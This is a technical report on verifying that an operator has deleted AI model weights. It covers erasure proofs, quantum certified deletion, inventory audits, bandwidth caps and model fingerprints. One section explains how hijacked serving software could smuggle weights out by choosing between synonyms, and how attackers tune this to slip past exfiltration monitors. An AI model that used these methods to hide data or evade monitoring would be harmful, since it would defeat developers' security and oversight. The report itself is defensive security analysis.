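The operator would still need to purge the flash drives, because even filling them to capacity can miss their spare area. Bursuc and colleagues say their method is not meant to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering earlier data.

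### Storage that nobody declared

The developer can set R equal to S only if it knows S. Suppose the operator declares 33.5 TB of storage per server but has also plugged in a 1 TB memory card, which can be as small as a fingernail. The server can then store all the random data, pass every check, and still keep a complete copy of the model.

This is a minor problem for a sensor, whose maker solders a known amount of memory to the board. But servers have slots and ports for adding storage, and they sit in buildings full of other machines. A physical inspection might find the extra card, but not a drive that someone took home a month earlier.

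### What researchers have tried

Nobody appears to have published a full proof of secure erasure on an AI server. The experiments so far have used much smaller machines. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first direct comparison, of seven protocols run on three microcontrollers with a laptop about a metre away. The experiments erased 2 KB on two of the devices and up to 8 KB on the third. Erasing more risked overwriting memory the program was using.

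With the fastest hash for each protocol, erasing and checking 8 KB took between 1.3 and 29.7 seconds. The fastest protocol guarantees only that 1/32 of the memory is erased. The next fastest took 1.9 seconds and is formally proven to erase everything, but its running time grows with the square of the memory size. One of the example servers has about four billion times as much storage, so the same chip would take around a trillion years to erase it.

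For the timed protocols, Gil-Pons and colleagues used 71 rounds, enough to guarantee with 99.9% confidence that 90% of the memory had been erased. Raising that to 99% of the memory would take hundreds of rounds, which they considered inefficient on these devices. A server could run the extra rounds, and would need to, because the unerased 10% of its storage could hold three copies of the model.

The closest work on AI hardware tests whether data is still in a GPU's memory. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) put a block of random data in that memory and query the GPU at unpredictable times. To answer, the GPU has to mix the stored block into a slow, memory-heavy hash. If someone has moved the block to the server's main memory, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection, and the answer arrives late.

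Monfared and colleagues designed this to reveal whether someone is secretly using a GPU for other work. They describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. They also use small rounding differences to identify the GPU's model, but another GPU of the same model would give the same result.

A developer could adapt the idea by making the block larger. A server in the example has 1.5 TB of GPU memory, so a block larger than 0.5 TB would leave no room there for the full model, and one larger than 1 TB would leave no room for the quantised version either. The weights could still be in main memory, on flash or in another building.

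### The copy-first argument

Better engineering could solve some of these problems, such as slow drives and missing timing equipment, but not the problem of a copy that left the machine before the test began.

Two hypothetical operators receive the same weights and can read them. Operator A never makes an extra copy, but Operator B copies the weights on the first night to a drive in another building and then disconnects the drive. When the developer orders deletion a year later, both operators carry out every step honestly, destroying the same keys, wiping the same kinds of drive and answering the same questions.

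The developer receives the same messages from both operators, apart from random numbers that follow the same distribution. Whatever rule it uses to judge those messages,

P(pass | copied earlier) = P(pass | never copied)

Adding more questions or signatures does not help, because operator B can answer them exactly as operator A does. If the developer put the chance of an earlier copy at 5% before the test, it should still put it at 5% after a perfect result. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) explains that copying ordinary information leaves nothing to detect. A server therefore cannot prove that it kept no secret backup.

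Deletion is still worth doing because it removes the copies that the operator has declared, and because a failed test or a refusal to take part is a good reason for suspicion. The argument covers only the messages from the deletion itself, so evidence from the first night, such as a record of 1 TB leaving the building, could still distinguish operator B from operator A.

### Assumptions that would block the argument

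The argument fails if operator B cannot make the copy or has nowhere to store it. That can happen in three ways, but each depends on conditions in place long before the deletion test.

| Assumption | What it prevents | Is it realistic for an AI server? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded storage | Putting the copy anywhere the test does not cover | Rarely, because operators can buy more drives |
| Isolation | Moving the copy off the machine | Perhaps, at a site that someone other than the operator guards |
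| Hardware that never exposes the weights | Reading the weights in the first place | Only if the TEE withstands the operator |

Isolation is much harder to arrange for weights than for malware. Someone removing malware from a sensor needs to isolate the sensor only during the test, because a copy on another machine does not make it any less clean. A developer withdrawing weights has to rule out copies on other machines, so it would have to keep the server isolated from the moment the weights arrived, including from people carrying drives.

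Relying on bounded storage has the same difficulty. Knowing the size of every drive on the last day does not rule out a copy on another drive the operator had earlier.

Hardware protection is the most practical of the three because it lets operator B use the network and buy as many drives as it likes. If the TEE has kept the weights and the data key secret, the operator could copy only encrypted files, and destroying the keys makes those useless. But the developer's confidence that no readable copy exists then depends on the TEE having stayed secure for the whole contract, and a memory test at the end adds nothing to it. If the operator broke the TEE in the first week, it could have copied the readable weights then, and the test would not reveal the copy.

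### Quantum certified deletion

Quantum physics offers another way around the argument, because nobody can reliably copy an unknown quantum state. A quantum bit, or qubit, can carry a 0 or a 1 in either of two encodings, called bases. Measuring it in the sender's basis gives the correct value, but measuring it in the other basis gives a random value and destroys the original.

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use this to let someone prove that they have given up any chance of reading an encrypted message. In outline, it works as follows:

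1. The sender encodes a string of random bits as qubits and chooses one of the two bases at random for each. The bits in one basis will hide the message, and the bits in the other will serve as checks.
2. The sender calculates *message ⊕ hash(hiding bits) ⊕ u* and sends the result with the qubits. Here u is another secret random string, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, giving 1 wherever they differ.
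3. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the basis of the check bits and sends back the results.
4. The sender confirms that the check bits are correct.

An honest deletion produces the correct check bits and destroys the hiding bits. The recipient doesn't know which qubits hold the check bits, so it can't measure only those. If it measured every qubit in the other basis to save the hiding bits, it would have to guess the check bits. With 100 check bits, its chance of guessing them all correctly would be one in 2^100.

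More elaborate attacks also fail, because the better the recipient can predict the check bits, the less it can know about the hiding bits. Broadbent and Islam prove this without assuming any limit on the recipient's computing power. The scheme tolerates some noise, and the sender and an honest recipient need only fairly simple equipment that prepares and measures one qubit at a time.

Operator B's plan fails here at the first step because the operator cannot copy the qubits and then convincingly delete the originals. After a valid deletion, the message stays secret even if the recipient later gets the decryption key.

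However, the recipient must not have that key before the deletion. Broadbent and Islam compare their scheme to returning a locked safe that the recipient never had the means to open. A recipient with both the key and the qubits could extract the message without disturbing the qubits, then produce a perfect certificate. Model weights are exposed in the same way from the first day, because the operator's server has to decrypt them to run the model.

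The model's size is another obstacle, because encoding 1 TB this way would take more than 8 trillion qubits, which the operator would have to preserve until the contract ended. The developer could instead encode only the 32-byte data key and send the weights as an ordinary encrypted file. That might one day suit a spare copy that the operator keeps for emergencies and never opens, but it would not help with a model in use.

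Coiteux-Roy and Wolf instead leave the message readable but scatter secret "trap" qubits through it. Anyone who reads a large part of the message will probably disturb the traps, so the method can detect reading but not prevent it. It is weak at detecting small thefts. With 1,000 message bits and 100 traps, someone could read one qubit and still pass more than 95% of the time. If the message were a model's weights, running the model would also disturb the traps, since that requires reading all the weights.

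*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends certified deletion to public-key encryption and to senders that have only ordinary communication links. Broadbent and Islam hoped for a version that would let the recipient compute on the data while it stayed encrypted. Khurana and Bartusek have since built one, according to *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022). In theory, the operator would then not need the key, but computing on encrypted data is already too slow for frontier models, and this version would also need quantum hardware on a scale that nobody has.

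### Secure software leasing

Certified deletion protects a message that the recipient has not read, but an operator needs a program that it can use and then give back. *Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2020) defines a scheme for this. The owner supplies the program as a quantum state, which the customer runs during the lease and then returns. After that, the customer should have no working copy left. The objection that the customer might have made an earlier copy does not apply, because the customer could not have duplicated the state.

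Ananth and La Placa's leasing method works only for some very simple programs in a class called evasive functions. An evasive function, such as a password checker, rejects nearly every input, and the inputs it accepts are hard to find. A language model, by contrast, gives a useful answer to almost anything a user types.

They also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no general method can make every program leasable. Some functions are impossible to lease even though nobody could reconstruct them by studying their outputs. This does not prove that leasing a language model is impossible.

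The original definition also assumes that a dishonest customer can run its copy only through the official procedure, as *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) explains. *Functional Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (2022) adds that this procedure checks the software's format each time. An operator that had stolen a model would write its own software and skip the check.

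Today's GPUs need the weights as ordinary numbers, and any program that can read those numbers can also save them, so the rule against copying quantum states doesn't protect them. To use leasing, the developer would have to turn the whole model into a quantum program and run it on a quantum computer, and no existing quantum computer is nearly large enough.

Leasing only the decryption key looks more practical. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (2024) describes schemes of this kind, which Kitagawa and Nishimaki introduced without the restriction to official software. After returning the key, the customer can no longer use it to decrypt anything. But the customer could decrypt the weights during the lease, save the readable file, and then return the key with a valid certificate.

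## Checking with audits, logs and model fingerprints

An operator can pass deletion tests even if it copied the weights earlier. But the copying may have left other evidence, such as an invoice for an extra drive or a record of a large transfer. Somebody has to start collecting this evidence before the weights arrive, and it is stronger if the operator cannot edit it.

### Serial numbers and supervised destruction

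On delivery day, the developer and the operator can list the serial number of every drive, processor and GPU in the four servers. With eight drives per server, the list includes 32 drives. When the contract ends, an auditor reads the numbers again, both electronically and from the labels, because labels are easy to swap. If only 31 drives match, the operator has to account for the other one.

Somebody also has to update the list whenever a drive moves. In the July 2025 draft of NIST's guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise recording each drive when it enters the organisation, when it leaves the place where it was last used, and when it arrives for sanitization. They warn that without the earlier records, an organisation can show only that it sanitized particular drives, not that it sanitized all of them. They also treat a drive exchanged under warranty as outside the organisation's control.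 The developer can avoid this by requiring the operator to keep its failed drives.

| Check | What it would catch | What a dishonest operator could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of serial numbers | A missing or replaced drive | A drive that was never on the list |
| Unannounced inspection | Extra storage or an opened server on that day | Anything in another building |
| Supervised destruction | An employee who keeps a drive instead of shredding it | A copy made before the drive reached the shredder |
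| Certificate of sanitization | A drive with no record, or an unsuitable method | Any drive that the signer left out |

Unannounced inspections during the contract are more useful than a scheduled one at the end, when the operator has had weeks to remove evidence of violations. An inspector can also compare the operator's purchase records with the hardware in the racks. If an invoice lists twelve new drives and only ten are in the building, it would be worth asking about the other two. Purchase records might not show a portable drive that an employee bought in a shop.

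In supervised destruction, the developer's representative checks each drive's serial number, watches the drive go into the shredder and examines the pieces. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a shredder that finishes normally but leaves pieces 50% larger than the organisation allows, so the sanitization does not count as effective. Supervision protects well against a careless or dishonest disposal worker, but much less against the operator's managers, who could have copied the drive beforehand.

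### NIST's certificate of sanitization

The certificate of destruction that a contract requires can follow NIST's sample form, the certificate of sanitization. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft calls for a separate record for each drive, with at least:

- the manufacturer, model, serial number and type of drive, and the computer or user it came from
- the sanitization method and technique, and the tool, including its version
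- the verification method, and where the drive is going, if known
- the name, job title, contact details and signature of each person who verified and validated the work, with the date and place

According to BitRaser's *What is a Certificate of Destruction?*, NIST changed the 2014 edition's sample form in the final version by renaming the "Validation" section "Concurrence" and dropping the fields for whether anyone had backed up the data and where the backup was. Those two fields matter a great deal for model weights, so the developer should restore them in its own version of the form.

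These fields don't require the signers to work for different companies, so an operator could have one technician wipe a drive and a colleague approve the result. For a frontier model, the operator's technician should sign for the work, and an independent auditor or the developer's representative should sign the concurrence. The contract should also require the auditor to read a sample of each drive's contents, because under the draft, elaborate sampling is unnecessary unless the organisation explicitly requires it.

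Software can fill in much of the certificate. A sample from Oracle gives a server's chassis number and lists each component's model, serial number, size and erasure status. It records start and end times 2 minutes 21 seconds apart and states that random sampling validated the erasure. Filling in the certificate automatically prevents typing errors and makes it harder to skip a drive by accident. But the software can list only what is connected to the server, so a drive that somebody unplugged beforehand would be missing from an otherwise correct certificate. The auditor would notice the gap only by comparing the certificate with the list from delivery day.

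An erasure certificate covers only the drives it lists, and even those may still hold recoverable data, since a drive can wrongly report that erasure succeeded. BitRaser's claim that a certificate "guarantees" that nobody can recover data from the erased devices is therefore too strong.

### Outbound traffic and bandwidth caps

A 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits, so the number of seconds needed to send it out of the building is 8 trillion divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

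| Connection speed | Full model, 1 TB | Quantised model, 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |

Network equipment can record the addresses, times and number of bytes for every connection without reading the contents, so this also works for encrypted traffic. A transfer of 1 TB should be easy to spot because a language model's answers are small. If each of the four servers produces 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, at about four bytes each, together they send only 1.3 megabits per second.

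The developer can therefore cap the outbound connection at 10 megabits per second without slowing the model's answers. A log may reveal a theft only after it is over, but a cap makes the theft take days, which gives somebody time to notice and cut the connection. The cap would be a nuisance if the same servers handled large files for the customer.

An operator that runs its own router can delete log entries, temporarily raise the cap or connect a second cable. An independent data-centre company or network provider should therefore control the equipment and keep the logs for the whole contract. It should also add up the traffic over months instead of looking only for sudden peaks, because 1 TB can be sent in about 93 days at one megabit per second, which could pass for ordinary use.

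A cap does almost nothing to protect the data key, because a 32-byte key takes only about 26 microseconds to send at 10 megabits per second. If the operator regularly sends encrypted backups to another site, the thief may already have the large file and need only the key.

Neither the log nor the cap would detect an employee who copies readable weights to a portable drive and carries it out. Locked racks, disabled ports and searches at the door can make this harder. But the searches may not help if the operator's managers ordered the theft, because the guards probably work for them.

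### Weights hidden in the model's answers

Even a strict cap has to let the model's answers through. A thief who takes over the serving software could hide the weights in those answers, a technique called steganography. For example, where two words fit equally well, the software might choose "large" to send a 0 and "big" to send a 1. The text would read normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect it. This could happen even on a server whose TEE works perfectly, if the approved software inside it is malicious.

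Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a way to detect this. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the software should nearly always pick the same token. The check has three steps:

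1. The system logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample from the log and recalculates which tokens the model should have picked.
3. A security team investigates answers that differ too much.

The trusted server can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes several times less compute than generating it. Checking is hard because honest servers' answers also differ slightly. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues therefore score how likely each token is given the seed, and check how highly the model ranked it. To avoid detection, a thief can use only token choices that pass as honest variation.

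The researchers tested four open models with 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, they calculated that the check would limit a thief to less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to carry hidden data, with a false-positive rate below 1%. Theft would therefore take at least 200 times as long. For a service that sends out about 1 TB of text a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The four servers in the example send only about 14 GB a day, so the theft would take 72 days without the check and around 40 years with it.

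These figures apply only if the thief has no other way to get the weights out. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft and side channels, and they trust the log and the checking server. A dishonest operator could copy the weights to a portable drive instead of spending 40 years hiding them in text. The method is better suited to cases where an intruder has taken over an honest operator's serving software. The developer would also need access to the customer's prompts, which a hospital or government agency may refuse. Running the checking server in a second TEE at the customer's site might solve that problem.

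Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine weak evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, supply a rule for this. Their monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

new score = old score × [1 + λ(A − q)]

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and 0 otherwise. The monitor uses trusted traffic to estimate q, a cautious upper limit on how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. It chooses λ, the weight given to the next answer, before seeing that answer. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues run seven such scores, each with a different threshold for a suspicious mismatch, and raise an alarm when their average reaches 200.

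On honest traffic, the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. After allowing for errors in estimating q, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee holds only while the mix of prompts, the model and the serving software match those in the trusted traffic, so the developer may have to recalibrate the monitor after an update.

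They simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each model and attack. Some attackers could not see how the seed affected each choice, while others could and hid data only where honest mismatches were common.

| Model | Typical answers before an alarm, attacker without the seed | Fastest attack tested with the seed, in bits per token | Share of those attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
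| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor detected every attacker without the seed and never raised a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the 2025 scoring method by raising an alarm at the first token it placed in its most serious category. That rule missed every attack without the seed and raised a false alarm on every matching honest stream. This is a good reason not to use the 2025 scores as a simple alarm, but it does not refute the limit on how much data can leak.

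Attackers with the seed were much harder to catch on the last two models, whose honest answers vary more. At 0.030 bits per token, sending 1 TB would take centuries on the four servers, but sending a 256-bit data key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the length in the test. This is another reason for the approved code to erase the data key before the model answers its first request.

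### Identifying a model that appears elsewhere

If a suspicious model turns up online, the developer has to show that it came from the developer's weights. A file's hash no longer matches the original after even the smallest change, but a model fingerprint is a feature that should remain in modified versions. Some fingerprints occur naturally in the weights or the model's internal calculations, and checking them usually requires the model file. Others, called watermarks, are added deliberately. For example, a developer might train the model to give a strange answer to a secret prompt, then test a suspect model by sending that prompt.

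Recent results for natural fingerprints are encouraging. *SELF* (2025) calculates a fingerprint from mathematical properties of the weight tables. In one test, an attacker fine-tuned Llama2-7B to change its fingerprint, but it stayed close to the original even after the model's performance was badly damaged. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares the models' internal calculations instead. Its similarity score stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model and remained stable when some of the weights were removed (pruning). Two rival fingerprints that use the weights directly became clearly weaker on some of the fine-tuned models.

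Deliberate marks have a more mixed record. The mark in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) survived quantisation, and most models kept it after further training on general instructions or medical conversations. *CTCC* (2025) spreads its secret trigger over several turns of a conversation. It was tested against fine-tuning, pruning and merging with other models, and in those experiments an older method, ProFlingo, resisted pruning poorly. In the tests for *EverTracer* (2025), some rival marks could not be verified after fine-tuning. The developer should test its chosen mark on its own model, using the compression tools a thief would be likely to use.

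A natural fingerprint is the same in every operator's copy, so it cannot identify which operator leaked the model. A developer can instead give each operator a version with a different mark. This takes extra work because each version has different weights and so needs its own tests and reference hash. The marks would help the developer prove in court that a leak came from a particular operator, though two operators who compared their copies might find the marks and remove them.

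Deliberate marks are also useful when one company builds on another's model. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was a retrained version of Meta's Llama 2, so a natural fingerprint might have pointed to both models. A mark that Mistral had added would have been better evidence of where the file came from.

In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) use fingerprints to enforce licences on models that customers can read and run themselves. They explain that a simple permission check would fail because anyone with the weights and code can find and remove it. Their practical system provides "next-day security", their term for catching misuse afterwards and penalising the user. This may deter a company that wants to sell a stolen model publicly, but not a thief who uses it in private.

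Developers can find a copy through its outputs only if they can send it prompts or see its answers. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a hidden copy at 5%, and thinks a thief would have a 20% chance of exposing it in one of these ways within a year. After a year of finding nothing, the estimate should fall only to about 4%. If the likely thief is an intelligence agency that would never expose the copy, it should stay at 5%.

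### Lessons from proposed AI agreements

Governments considering AI treaties face a similar problem, because each wants evidence that the others are not secretly breaking the rules. Researchers have proposed combining several kinds of evidence, each meant to cover gaps in the rest.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using security cameras in data centres, information from equipment suppliers, and satellite or infrared images. Inspectors would visit suspect sites and could check buildings for hidden rooms during construction. The paper acknowledges that an underwater or otherwise well-hidden data centre would still be hard to find with these methods. A copy of the weights is far easier to hide because it fits on a drive that can be kept in a desk drawer.

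*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes that countries inspect one another's AI hardware and then monitor it continuously. One version of the plan relies on TEEs. The other puts the hardware in secured enclosures and adds network devices that make a cryptographic commitment to all traffic, which is a short code that fixes what the data was without revealing it. If a dispute arises, the inspected country can reveal the data in a neutral data centre, where the code proves that nobody has changed it.

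A developer could use the same arrangement from delivery day. An enclosure around the four servers, with an independent guard and one monitored network connection, would make it much harder to add a drive or attach a probe. The commitments would be more useful than an ordinary traffic log because an auditor could later demand the contents of a suspicious transfer and search them for weights. If the transfer was encrypted, the operator would also have to hand over the key. The network devices still need development, and Harack and colleagues leave open how expensive and difficult it would be to install them at scale.

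Inspections can also expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would reveal information that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. A hospital or defence ministry might likewise refuse an inspection for reasons unrelated to the weights. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden copy if the operator never contractually agreed to inspections.

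*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, calls it "extremely difficult" to demonstrate credibly that nobody has copied training data. Showing that something does not exist is usually much harder than showing that it does. The same difficulty applies to weights, which are also just files.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping a model's weights in a few monitored locations, with security strong enough to withstand insiders, including the developer's own staff. This supports serving ten customers from two well-guarded sites instead of sending the weights to ten buildings. The developer would have fewer drives to track and fewer people to trust, although some customers would not accept a model hosted outside their own premises.

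Harack and colleagues also suggest tracking scarce resources, especially computing power. Tracking computing power can't limit the number of copies, because copying the weights takes very little of it, but running a frontier model takes many GPUs. If auditors can account for nearly all of an operator's GPUs, the operator will have few left to run a hidden copy. It could still keep the copy until it buys more GPUs, or give it to someone who already has them.
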